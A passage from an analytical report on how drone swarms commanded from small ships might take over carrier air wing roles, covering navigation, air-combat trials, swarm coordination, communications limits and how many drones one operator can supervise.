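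China would face many of the same difficulties in attacking a carrier. A Royal Australian Air Force note on a proposal to combine satellites, AI and missile swarms against carriers calls its feasibility highly uncertain because of problems with sensing and targeting. These difficulties reassured American officials for years. The Hudson Institute's article on hedge forces argues that the positions are now partly reversed, since US forces would have to find and hit an invasion fleet from 500 miles or more away, while China, fighting close to home, would have many ways to disrupt that process.

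## Flying, fighting and dividing work without a pilot

Once a drone force knows where its target is, the drones have to reach it, survive on the way and divide the attack among themselves. In an air wing, the aircrew do most of this. Software does some of these jobs far better than others, so success at one is weak evidence that it can do the rest. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about military software in general in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They distinguish software that guides a weapon over the last stretch to its target, software that runs a whole engagement alone and software that controls a swarm, and argue that a criticism of one may not apply to another.

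The table lists six jobs, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Job | In simulation | In live trials | In combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a course | Yes | Routine | Routine, in cruise missiles and one-way attack drones |
| Navigating without satellite signals | Yes | Yes over land, harder over open sea | Yes, in cruise missiles since 1991 |
| Avoiding threats | Yes, when the software knows where they are | Collision avoidance is in service on the F-16 | Preplanned routes around known defences; little public evidence of drones reacting by themselves |
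| Fighting other aircraft | Software has beaten human pilots | Mock fights with a pilot aboard; missile shots at target drones | A remotely flown Predator fired at an Iraqi fighter, which shot it down |
| Sharing out tasks | Yes, for 100 drones or more | A contest with up to 25 drones a side | Not on any meaningful scale |
| Replanning after losses | Yes, with perfect radios | Little public evidence | No well-documented case |

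### Flying a route

An autopilot holds a course by comparing the aircraft's heading, height and speed with the planned ones and moving the controls to correct any difference. In December 2026, four US Air Force combat drones, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s, flew from Nevada to Florida for their first large exercise with crewed fighters (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). The Air Force has ordered both types into production and wants at least 500 such drones by 2032. Landing on a carrier is harder than holding a course, but the X-47B drone did so in 2013.

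Most drones find their position from satellite signals, which are weak and easy to jam. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) reports that jamming brought down 46 drones at a show in Hong Kong. An aircraft can instead use inertial navigation, which works out its position by adding up its accelerations and turns since take-off, but small errors build up. A good system drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour, and the cheap sensors in small drones drift much faster.

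On the 1,000-mile flights compared earlier, a jet drone with a good system would arrive about two nautical miles off course, and a propeller drone about eight. Neither error matters much, because the target could have moved much farther in the meantime. The trip home is a bigger problem. After 16 hours in the air, the propeller drone could be 16 nautical miles off course, looking for a small ship that has also moved and may have turned off its transmitters to hide. Over land, an aircraft can correct the drift by matching the ground to a stored map, as Tomahawk cruise missiles did in the 1991 war with Iraq, but the open sea has no landmarks to match.

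Avoiding threats is easy to automate when their locations are known, because software can plan a route around a radar. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says it isn't technically hard to make drones change route or turn back when they meet jamming. The F-16 already has software that takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground or another aircraft. This software has saved a number of lives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

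In both cases the software responds in a simple way to a hazard it can recognise. A drone that meets an unexpected missile has seconds to react, and turning away may use up the fuel it needs for the attack or leave a gap in the search. If it turned away from every possible threat, an enemy could keep it from its target without hitting it.

### Air combat

The public trials of air combat software and combat drones differ in who was aboard and what they were fighting.

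| Trial | Opponent | Weapons | Aboard the test aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulated | Safety pilot |
| X-62A, September 2023 | F-16s with human pilots, in planned set-ups | None fired | Safety pilots |
| Centaur on a Gripen E, May and June 2025 | A Gripen D with a human pilot, in planned set-ups | Simulated | Pilot able to take over |
| Kızılelma, November 2025 | A jet-powered target drone | One real missile, which hit | Nobody |
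| YFQ-42A, announced December 2026 | A target that existed only as data | One real missile | Nobody |

In none of these trials did an aircraft with nobody aboard face an opponent that was trying to win.

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. The dogfighting software came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded good moves in billions of simulated situations. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the software consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so some of those wins may have needed turns that would have broken a real jet. The developers added limits on airframe load before the aircraft flew against people.

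The X-62A made 12 flights in December 2022 using one set of programs for long-range combat and another for dogfights, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, but some differences from the simulated results. By the time the X-62A flew against crewed F-16s, the team had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

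In those later fights, the testers began with defensive moves, then let the software attack, and finally flew the jets nose to nose. An officer from the test pilot school said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which is probably their combined speed (DefenseScoop, 2024). Safety pilots were on board at all times, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). The flights are good evidence that software can manoeuvre a fighter hard near another without hitting it. That is a real achievement, because human pilots have had dozens of mid-air collisions in the F-16 and F/A-18 over the past few decades. But nobody outside the programme knows how well the software fought, because DARPA's programme manager refused to say who won, citing classification.

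Centaur, from the German company Helsing, is an AI agent for long-range air combat, in which each side fires at aircraft it can detect only with sensors. Saab flew it three times on a Gripen E, an ordinary production fighter, the third time against a Gripen D. Accounts differ on its role in firing. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that it "issued fire commands", while Saab's announcement, in EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025), says it "cued the pilot to fire". Saab's wording, which leaves the decision with the pilot, is probably more exact.

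An airborne early warning aircraft sent both Gripens targeting data. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that testers cut off outside data in some runs, but it gives no separate results for them. Those runs matter most for a small command ship, which would have no Hawkeye to provide such data. A Helsing executive said Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours of simulation, and Saab's innovation chief expected the number of pilots who could still beat such software to shrink fast. Both companies are selling the product, but their confidence has some basis, because long-range combat is largely about distance, speed and timing, which a simulator can reproduce fairly well. Simulators are much less reliable at predicting what an enemy will do.

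Turkey's Kızılelma test used a real drone and a real missile, but it is weaker evidence about software. The drone's maker, Baykar, says its own radar detected and tracked the target, according to a press release carried in Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025). Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* gives a similar account. But five crewed F-16s took part in the test, and TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025) notes that they could have supplied the targeting data. It adds that it is unclear whether someone in an F-16 or on the ground was controlling the drone.

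Baykar also claimed that no other drone had ever fired at an aircraft. But TWZ lists earlier cases, including an American Reaper that shot down a target drone with a heat-seeking missile in 2017. In the least encouraging case, a Predator fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG-25, and the MiG then shot the Predator down. The Reaper and the Predator were both slow propeller drones, so the Predator's defeat is weak evidence of how a jet drone would perform.

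A target drone simulates a fighter poorly but a cruise missile or an attack drone fairly well. Kızılelma's success therefore suggests that drones could take over some of the Super Hornets' work of shooting down cruise missiles and attack drones.

The US Air Force is testing in small steps. A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile for the first time in July 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). The YFQ-42A then fired one from its internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Firing at a digital target can show whether the drone releases the missile safely and passes it the right data, but not whether the missile would hit. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) says the firings lead up to a validation event in December.

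The most relevant step for a swarm came in November, when Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of these drones in formation using long-range air combat tactics (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Australia's Ghost Bat had joined a US-led Pacific exercise by July, according to *An Australian CCA flew in a Pacific exercise* (Novelly, 2026).

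### How a swarm flies together

In a distributed swarm, no single computer steers all the drones. Yao and colleagues describe a loop that each drone keeps repeating:

1. It reads its sensors to find its own position and speed.
2. It sends these to the other drones and receives theirs.
3. It works out its distance and speed relative to them.
4. It computes its next movement and makes it.

In the last step the drone has to balance three aims, which a simplified formula can express:

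$$\mathbf{v} = a\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{goal}} + b\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{apart}} + c\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{together}}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity the drone tries to reach. The first term moves it towards its destination, the second away from obstacles and other drones, and the third back towards the group. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the weight of each term. If $c$ is too large, a drone may follow its neighbours into an obstacle, and if it is too small, the swarm drifts apart.

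Sharing positions also spreads errors, a known weakness of this kind of swarm. If one drone's estimate of its own position is wrong, its neighbours steer by it too, and Yao and colleagues found in simulation that this can cause collisions.

Position data also goes out of date quickly. In *SwarmNxt*, Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues (2026) flew six small drones that sent one another their planned paths and had a tenth of a second to compute each new plan. None collided in about two hours of flying, which included a manoeuvre with all six converging on the centre of a circle. The radio network lost 0.2 per cent of the messages. At their top speed of 10 metres a second, the drones moved at most a metre between plans. A jet at 450 knots would move 23 metres in the same time, so jets would need to fly much farther apart or exchange messages more often.

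The drones flew in easy conditions, in an indoor space eight metres square where external cameras tracked them and a central computer sent them their positions. Toumieh and colleagues therefore call the planning decentralised, but not the whole system. Nothing comparable to the tracking cameras would exist at sea. In a second test, four drones avoided obstacles using their own cameras, but this took up 95 per cent of each drone's graphics processor.

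### Who gets which task

Besides flying together, the drones have to divide targets and search areas among themselves, and there are several ways to do this.

Under central assignment, every drone reports to one computer, which sends back orders. In an auction, an auctioneer announces a task, each free drone bids according to how near or how well armed it is, and the best bidder gets the task. With full sharing, every drone sends its data to all the others, and each works out the same plan for itself. Under local rules, a drone reacts only to its neighbours, for example by taking the nearest target that none of them has claimed.

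The table shows how many messages have to arrive for each drone to get one task, assuming a separate auctioneer and, for local rules, six neighbours per drone.

| Method | 10 drones | 100 drones | If a member drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | 20 | 200 | The centre gives its task to another drone. If the centre itself fails, nobody gets new orders |
| Auction | 120 | 10,200 | The auctioneer sells the task again once it notices the silence. If the auctioneer fails, another has to take over |
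| Full sharing | 90 | 9,900 | The others recompute the plan. Any that missed the news may pick the wrong target |
| Local rules | 60 | 600 | Neighbours close the gap, but a distant task may stay undone |

The differences hardly matter with ten drones, but with a hundred, auctions and full sharing need about 50 times as many messages as central assignment. Designers can reduce the number of messages by broadcasting to all drones at once or packing several bids into one message. Toumieh and colleagues gave each drone its own network and let only essential messages cross between networks, because a flood of messages from other drones can delay a drone's own flight commands.

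Central assignment uses few resources and usually gives good plans, but Yao and colleagues regard it as less resilient because it has a single point of failure. It might be sensible to plan centrally before launch and have the drones switch to auctions or local rules when they lose contact with the ship. They would have to notice the loss at about the same time, because if half of them kept to the old plan, two drones could attack one enemy ship while another escaped.

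Computing power isn't the main difficulty in dividing work among drones. There are 3.6 million ways to match ten drones to ten tasks, but standard methods find the best one in roughly a thousand steps. Matching a hundred drones to a hundred tasks takes about a million steps, which a small computer can do in well under a second. *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation* (2022) describes software that learned to spread a swarm against incoming attackers. With 100 drones, each step of the simulation took 0.025 seconds on a laptop. The software handled the most common patterns of attack but, according to the paper, still needs testing against an intelligent enemy.

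### What coordination is worth

Suppose ten drones each pick one of ten tasks at random. The chance that none of them picks a particular task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. On average the drones therefore cover about 6.5 tasks, while coordinated drones cover all ten. Covering every task by random choice would take about 29 drones on average.

The benefit is smaller when the drones often fail. If $m$ is the number of tasks, $n$ the number of drones and $p$ the chance that a drone completes the task it picks, drones choosing at random complete on average

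$$m\left[1-\left(1-\frac{p}{m}\right)^{n}\right]$$

tasks. Ten coordinated drones with ten tasks complete $10p$.

| Chance that each drone succeeds | Coordinated | At random | Gain from coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6.5 | 54% |
| 50% | 5 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 20% | 2 | 1.8 | 9% |

The 20 per cent row matches the one-way drones in the earlier cost example. Most of them never arrive, so it rarely matters that two were heading for the same target. Dividing up the tasks helps much more with expensive, reliable drones, the kind that would have to replace Super Hornets.

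This leaves out timing. Drones that arrive together may get through defences that would stop them one by one, which would raise $p$. RUSI's commentary refers to evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, without good planning software, are less efficient than smaller salvos. That suggests coordination is valuable even for cheap drones, though other factors, such as better defences, could also explain it.

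Replanning after losses has limits. If three of the ten drones crash on the way, the remaining seven can cover only seven tasks at once, however well they coordinate. Replanning can ensure that the three uncovered tasks are the least important. It can also assign a second task to a reusable drone with enough weapons and fuel, but not to a one-way drone.

### Simulating swarm battles

Live swarm battles are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times with different numbers and types of drone, so Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*. (This is Abram Clark, a physicist at the Naval Postgraduate School, not the Hudson Institute's Bryan Clark.) Part of the study builds on the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, a live contest in which teams from the US military academies flew up to 25 drones a side with model weapons.

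Teams in the contest could use local targeting, in which each drone goes for the nearest enemy, or global targeting, in which an algorithm assigns each drone a different enemy. Global targeting worked better, and steering towards a target's predicted position worked better than steering towards its current one. The number of drones also made a large difference.

In the simulation based on the contest, defenders chase attackers that have scattered. At every step, the software assigns the nearest defender to the attacker that has got farthest away, then the nearest remaining defender to the next farthest, and so on. A group of defenders can handle extra attackers with little delay up to a limit, after which the chase lengthens in proportion to the number of attackers. That limit is proportional to the number of defenders raised to the power of 1.5, so doubling the defenders multiplies it by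 about 2.8. In one case, better path planning let five defenders do a job for which the standard method had used all ten, but Clark and colleagues warn that the calculation may be too slow to use during a fight.

Another simulation pits two armed swarms against each other, with the attackers heading for something valuable, such as a ship. In a sample fight between 40 attackers and 40 defenders with identical weapons, the attackers destroyed every defender and then the target. They had steered around the defenders, who flew straight at them. Over many such fights, the effective number of attackers came out as

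$$N_{\text{eff}} = A\,N_a\left(\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_d}\right)^{0.6}$$

where $N_a$ is the actual number of attackers, $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_d$ are the two sides' rates of fire, and $A$ depends on the range of their weapons. Defenders need to number about twice $N_{\text{eff}}$ to win. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the defenders required, while doubling the attackers' rate of fire raises it by only about half.

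Clark and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose between designs. Against 50 attackers, by the formula, the defence would need about 99 drones that fire twice as fast as the attackers but have two thirds of their range, or about 83 that match them in both. The longer-ranged drone is the better buy unless it costs over 20 per cent more. Below a certain range, the defenders become nearly useless, and the effective number of attackers rises ten to a hundred times.

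The figure of twice $N_{\text{eff}}$ may be optimistic for defending a ship. Clark and colleagues count even one surviving attacker as a failure, but the curve they fitted to their results shows about a fifth of the attackers surviving at that point.

Their third simulation is the most informative about losses. A group of underwater drones divides an area into strips, and each drone searches one. If a drone is lost, so are any findings it hasn't passed to a neighbour. Groups that communicate also rearrange the search to cover the lost drone's strip. To search 80 per cent of the area, a group that doesn't communicate needs roughly ten times the effective size of one that does. Effective size combines the number of drones with their speed, sensor range and loss rate.

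A group of drones that can communicate covers nearly all of a search area if it can sweep, on average, a total of about twice that area before losing every member. The total has to exceed 20 times the area if the drones can't communicate. For a fleet likely to suffer heavy losses, a working radio link may help more than many extra drones.

However, the simulated drones get news of each loss immediately, and none of the three simulations includes delays, lost messages or limited bandwidth. Global targeting in the chase also assumes that every defender has perfect information, and the attackers never change course. Clark and colleagues say that their formulas describe the models and may not fit real engagements. The large advantage from communication is probably real, but an enemy who interrupted the messages would reduce it by an amount that can't be predicted from the study.

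### Large swarms in the air and at sea

Live trials have involved large numbers of drones for about a decade. According to RUSI's commentary, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 from one ground station in 2015, and the US military released 100 small Perdix drones from the air a year later. But the commentary describes today's technology as one operator directing many drones, and says swarming has not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Even if one operator can attack very effectively with many drones, that doesn't show the drones could reorganise themselves after losing contact.

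The US Navy's public work on drone swarms is at an early stage. At an exercise in 2024, it tried planning software that simulates thousands of combinations of air, surface and underwater drones to find a good mix for a mission. The software doesn't control the drones. The Pentagon also wants small drone boats that can chase an evading vessel as a group, even after losing contact with the people in charge. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy is Using AI to Plan Out Drone Swarm Operations* (2025) says this would go beyond the state of the art, since Ukraine's drone boats needed a human operator on a satellite link to attack.

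DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ended in 2021, aimed to use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) compares how often and how long drones blocked one another in the programme's last field exercise and in a simulator using the same mission plans. The comparison had to leave out the ground robots, and it was difficult partly because the simulator gave every type of drone the same flight dynamics.

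A small command ship would probably have worse congestion, because all its drones would return to one deck. If 50 returned together and the ship could land one a minute, the last would circle for 49 minutes. At 125 knots, it would burn enough fuel to fly about 100 nautical miles. The ship could shorten the queue by launching its drones in smaller groups, but then fewer would reach the target together.

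## Commanding a swarm from a ship

In the search simulations described above, groups of drones that could exchange messages did far better than groups that couldn't. The simulated drones had perfect radios and no commander, but real drones would have to take orders from people on a ship that may be hundreds of miles away and trying to avoid detection.

### Four ways to send an order

The ship can transmit directly to a drone, pass the order through another aircraft, send it by satellite, or load the instructions before launch.

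| Path | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | About 135 nautical miles to a drone at 10,000 feet | The link ends at the horizon, and an enemy may locate the ship |
| Airborne relay | A few hundred miles for each relay | The relays have to stay in the air, and an enemy can shoot them down |
| Satellite | Almost anywhere | Outages, jamming and competition for capacity |
| Instructions loaded before launch | As far as the drone can fly | Nobody can change the orders |

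Radios that carry video use frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth cuts them off. (Short-wave radio reaches much farther, but it carries little data.) The greatest distance between two antennas, in nautical miles, is

$$d = 1.23\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their heights in feet. Each antenna has its own horizon at a distance of $\sqrt{2Rh}$, where $R$ is the radius of the Earth. Two antennas can just reach each other when their horizons touch, so the two distances add. Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by making $R$ a third larger than it really is. Converting feet to nautical miles then gives the 1.23.

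| Height of the drone | Reach from a 100-foot mast |
|---|---|
| 300 feet | 34 nautical miles |
| 1,000 feet | 51 |
| 10,000 feet | 135 |
| 25,000 feet | 207 |

Doubling the height of the mast to 200 feet adds only about five miles of range, so a carrier has hardly any advantage over a frigate. The drone's height matters much more. A drone that drops to 300 feet to get under an enemy ship's radar loses contact with its own ship if that ship is more than 34 miles away.

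Relays extend the reach much further, because two aircraft at 25,000 feet can communicate when almost 390 nautical miles apart. To control a drone at 10,000 feet and 1,000 nautical miles away, a ship would need three relays, for example at 200, 450 and 690 nautical miles. If the relays were like the surveillance drone in the tracking example, with 16 hours' endurance at 125 knots, the farthest one would spend 11 of those hours travelling to and from its position. Keeping all three positions filled would take about six drones in the air at any time, in addition to those searching for or attacking targets.

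The Navy also tried balloons about 20 feet across for long-distance communications in 2023, according to TWZ's *Silent Swarm Exercise Accelerates Navy’s Path To Distributed Electronic Warfare Future* (2024).

Al-Kamali, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications*, found that earlier surveys of drone relays mostly covered civilian networks and largely left out jamming. They cite a US military requirement for links that work 99.99 per cent of the time and deliver messages in less than a tenth of a second.

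Satellites avoid the horizon problem, and the Navy has already used one to control an MQ-25 in Illinois from a carrier in the Pacific. A satellite in high, geostationary orbit adds about a quarter of a second each way, which is too slow for the requirement that Al-Kamali and colleagues cite. That delay would matter for steering a drone but hardly for assigning it a target. Networks of satellites in low orbit, such as SpaceX's Starlink, have much shorter delays.

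But a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed surface vessels drifting off California for almost an hour in a Navy test, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on internal Navy documents. A link that works 99.99 per cent of the time can fail for only about 53 minutes a year, roughly the length of this one outage. Connection problems had disrupted other tests in the weeks before. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that a cheap service available everywhere is still worth the risk. That seems right for tests and most peacetime work, but in a war with China the satellites would be an obvious target.

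A drone that follows instructions loaded before launch needs no communications link, and cruise missiles have worked this way for decades. This method suits fixed targets such as bridges and airfields. A warship could move a long way during the flight, so the drone would have to find and identify it unaided or get an update on the way.

### Why drones can't all send video

Suppose 200 drones each send video at 2 megabits per second. Together they need 400 megabits per second, all of which must pass through the relays or the satellite. If each drone sends only its position and condition, at 1 kilobit per second, together they need 0.2 megabits per second, 2,000 times less.

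The Navy has run into this limit with far fewer than 200 drones. In April 2025 it was testing drone boats and aerial drones together in California when Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control several at once. A Navy safety report, quoted by Marine Link, said the tests had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also faulted radios and a network system from two other companies, so switching suppliers might not solve the problem.

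Sending less data also makes a link harder to jam. The power a receiver needs is roughly proportional to the data rate, so a position report needs only about a two-thousandth of the power that video does. Sent at full power, it can get through much heavier interference.

This is a strong reason to put recognition software on the drone, which can then report a probable frigate and its position in a few hundred bits. But the tests of recognition software showed that such reports may well be wrong, and nobody on the ship can check them without pictures.

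Still pictures are a reasonable compromise. In the earlier example, software looking for five warships among 500 ships flagged about 15 of them. If the drones sent one 100-kilobyte picture of each, the total would be 12 megabits, as much as one drone's video link carries in six seconds. A person who spent 30 seconds on each picture would finish in under eight minutes. This check would catch many of the false alarms, but not a warship that the software had missed, because the drone would not send a picture of it.

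### How giving orders can reveal the ship

An enemy can locate a transmitter from its radio signals. One receiver can measure a signal's direction, and the transmitter lies where the bearings from two receivers cross. Navies therefore limit their radio and radar transmissions, a practice called emission control.

The horizon formula also applies to enemy receivers. An aircraft at 40,000 feet can in principle pick up signals from a 100-foot mast 258 nautical miles away. A command ship transmitting to a drone at 10,000 feet, which can be at most 135 nautical miles away, might therefore reveal itself to an enemy aircraft almost twice as far away.

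The ship can reduce the risk by aiming a narrow beam at a satellite or a relay, so that little of the signal goes in other directions. The relay then broadcasts the order, and an enemy who traces the broadcast finds the relay rather than the ship. Carrier groups already do something similar with Hawkeyes, which pass messages between units that cannot reach one another. The ship can also receive without transmitting, although many data links are designed for it to acknowledge each message.

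Short orders also make the ship's signals harder to detect. An order of 1,000 bits takes a thousandth of a second to send at 1 megabit per second. But if each of 200 drones needed a new order every ten minutes, the ship would transmit 20 times a minute, giving the enemy thousands of chances a day to detect a signal.

Emission control, which limits a ship's transmissions to avoid detection, conflicts with close supervision of drones. The ship has to transmit often to steer them, request data from them and correct their mistakes. If it stays silent, it has to rely on the drones' software or let someone else give the orders. People ashore could send orders by satellite while the ship only launched and recovered the drones, but the force would then depend entirely on that satellite link.

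Admiral Caudle, the Navy's top officer, said in February 2026 that "communications will be disrupted" in a war, according to *West 2026* (Fabey, 2026). He would therefore let commanders who know the aim of an operation act without asking permission. This old naval practice is sensible for people, because a captain who loses contact can work out what the admiral would have wanted, but a drone can do only what its designers and planners provided for.

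### When the link fails

The planners have to decide before launch what each drone will do if it loses contact. The main choices all cost something.

| Response | Where it works best | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the last orders | Short flights against fixed targets | The orders go out of date |
| Circle and wait | Brief interruptions | Fuel, and time in which the enemy may find the drone |
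| Climb until the link returns | A drone that has gone below the horizon | Enemy radars can detect it from farther away |
| Take orders from another ship or aircraft | The loss of the command ship | Compatible equipment and codes on both sides |
| Fly home | Expensive, reusable drones | The mission, and the ship may have moved |

Climbing to regain contact with its ship also exposes a drone to enemy radar at longer range. By the horizon formula, a drone 80 nautical miles from its ship would have to fly at about 3,000 feet to regain contact. An enemy warship with its radar on a mast as tall as the ship's could then detect the drone from 80 nautical miles away.

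A navy would probably set different rules for different drones that lose their link to the ship, so that a surveillance drone kept searching while an expensive strike drone turned back. If they all flew home, the enemy could stop an attack with jamming alone, but a commander could not call off an attack on the wrong ship if they all carried on. The navy would have to decide separately whether a drone that has lost contact may still fire.

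Stopping is not always safe either. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water.

Losing the command ship would be worse than a broken link, because no one could restore contact from there. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the problem in November 2026, after the Theodore Roosevelt's strike group had sailed with an uncrewed surface vessel. One remedy is to let another controller take over. The Navy and the Air Force are working on ways to pass control of drones between them in flight, according to TWZ's *Supercarrier USS George H.W. Bush Now Has First Of its Kind Drone* (2024). The new controller would still have to be within reach and have people free to do the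 work.

### How many drones one person can supervise

The number of drones that one person can handle determines how small the crew can be. Researchers call it the fan-out. The usual formula goes back to Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, and Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give it as

$$\text{drones per person} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

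Neglect time is how long a drone can go without attention before its work falls below an acceptable standard. Interaction time is how long a person needs, on average, to bring it back up to that standard. If each drone can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to 20 others in the meantime, and so can manage 21 in total.

Nehme and Cummings point out that the formula assumes drones ask for help one at a time and get it at once. It also assumes an operator who never rests while a drone needs something and who always picks the right drone. Since none of this holds, they add waiting time:

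$$\text{drones per person} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{time in the queue} + \text{time unnoticed}} + 1$$

If each drone waits 30 seconds in the queue and another 30 seconds before the operator notices it, the number falls from 21 to 7.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of how fast the waits grow. In the next table, the averages are still ten minutes and 30 seconds, but the actual times vary at random.

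| Drones for one operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds |
| 21 | 87% | 1.6 minutes |
| 30 | 99% | 4.6 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | 9.5 minutes |

At 450 knots, a jet drone flies about 12 nautical miles in 1.6 minutes. Even this table understates delays in combat, because it assumes that the drones run into trouble independently. A missile attack or a burst of jamming could make all 21 drones need help at once, and the last would wait ten minutes.

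Figures from laboratory robots can mislead in the same way. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports that, in the most demanding of four tasks, which involved a test tube, a person spent 42 seconds helping one robot in about 23 minutes. Ten such robots would keep one operator busy only 31 per cent of the time, but the paper warns that this average sets no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different model, which it describes as more accurate than the usual ones.

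If each operator could control 21 drones, a force of 200 would need ten operators at a time. At 7 drones each, it would need 29. Working two 12-hour watches would bring the total to 20 or 58 people. Portugal's drone ship, the D. João II, has a total crew of about 50.

Neglect time also limits how long a ship can go without transmitting. If its drones need attention every ten minutes, the ship cannot stop transmitting for an hour without their performance declining. Better autonomy would therefore allow a smaller crew and make the ship harder to find.

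### What people have managed in trials

The best evidence for a very high ratio of robots to commanders comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which aimed at swarms of 250 robots in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021, at an army training town at Fort Campbell, two people took turns commanding about 100 small ground and air robots through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm produced 12,181 estimates of their workload from sensor readings of speech, noise, movement and signs of mental effort, and from a model of how much each commander had to look at. It classed 3.2 per cent of the estimates as overload, and the commanders still completed their missions.

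A hundred robots is far more than the 21 in the textbook example, mainly because the commanders dealt for the most part with groups. They would order a group to survey a building, and software picked the robots and planned their routes. If 100 robots fly in ten groups, they count as ten units in the formula.

The conditions also helped. The commanders had a detailed map and a mission plan that the team could rehearse in simulation. Printed tags that cameras could read easily stood in for people, bombs and other objects. The robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, so a crash mattered little. A naval commander would worry more about losing each aircraft and would get much less certain reports of what it had found.

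Communications were still a problem. The robots used a mobile phone network and needed a clear line to its base station, so some regularly lost contact. Adams and colleagues also designed the system for a commander who would be near the fighting and have a fast, reliable link.

A second OFFSET system, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), was designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles. Its developers say that by the last exercises they could consistently field large swarms using mission-level orders. This agrees with the Fort Campbell result, where the operator also gave orders to groups.

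Watching drones one by one is much harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate how hard they had worked.

When the swarm in the study shrank by only two drones from one clip to the next, people tended to find the task as hard as before, or harder than if the number had never changed. After a small increase, they found it the same or easier. When the number changed by eight or more, the difference in perceived effort faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. So an operator who loses a drone here and there in battle may not find the work much easier, and one who suddenly takes over another ship's drones may make more mistakes.

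Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were online volunteers watching dots, and that a real system would report a missing drone automatically. They expect real operators to spend their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Nobody has yet measured operators' workload with a swarm at sea under jamming, with a live enemy and real weapons, which would settle the size of the crew.

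### The control room on the Roosevelt

The Navy's most advanced shipboard control room for drones is on a large carrier. In March 2026, USS Theodore Roosevelt became the first carrier with a fully operational Unmanned Air Warfare Center, where crews will fly the MQ-25 tanker. USS George H.W. Bush had received the first test installation in August 2024 (Barrett 2026, *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center*).

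The drone control center on the USS *Theodore Roosevelt* contains operator stations with rows of monitors. TWZ's *USS Theodore Roosevelt Is The First Carrier With A Drone Control Center* (2026) describes the hardware as much like the stations from which the Air Force has flown its Predators and Reapers. Lockheed Martin supplies the stations and the software for planning missions and controlling the aircraft. The wider system connects them to networks on the ship and ashore.

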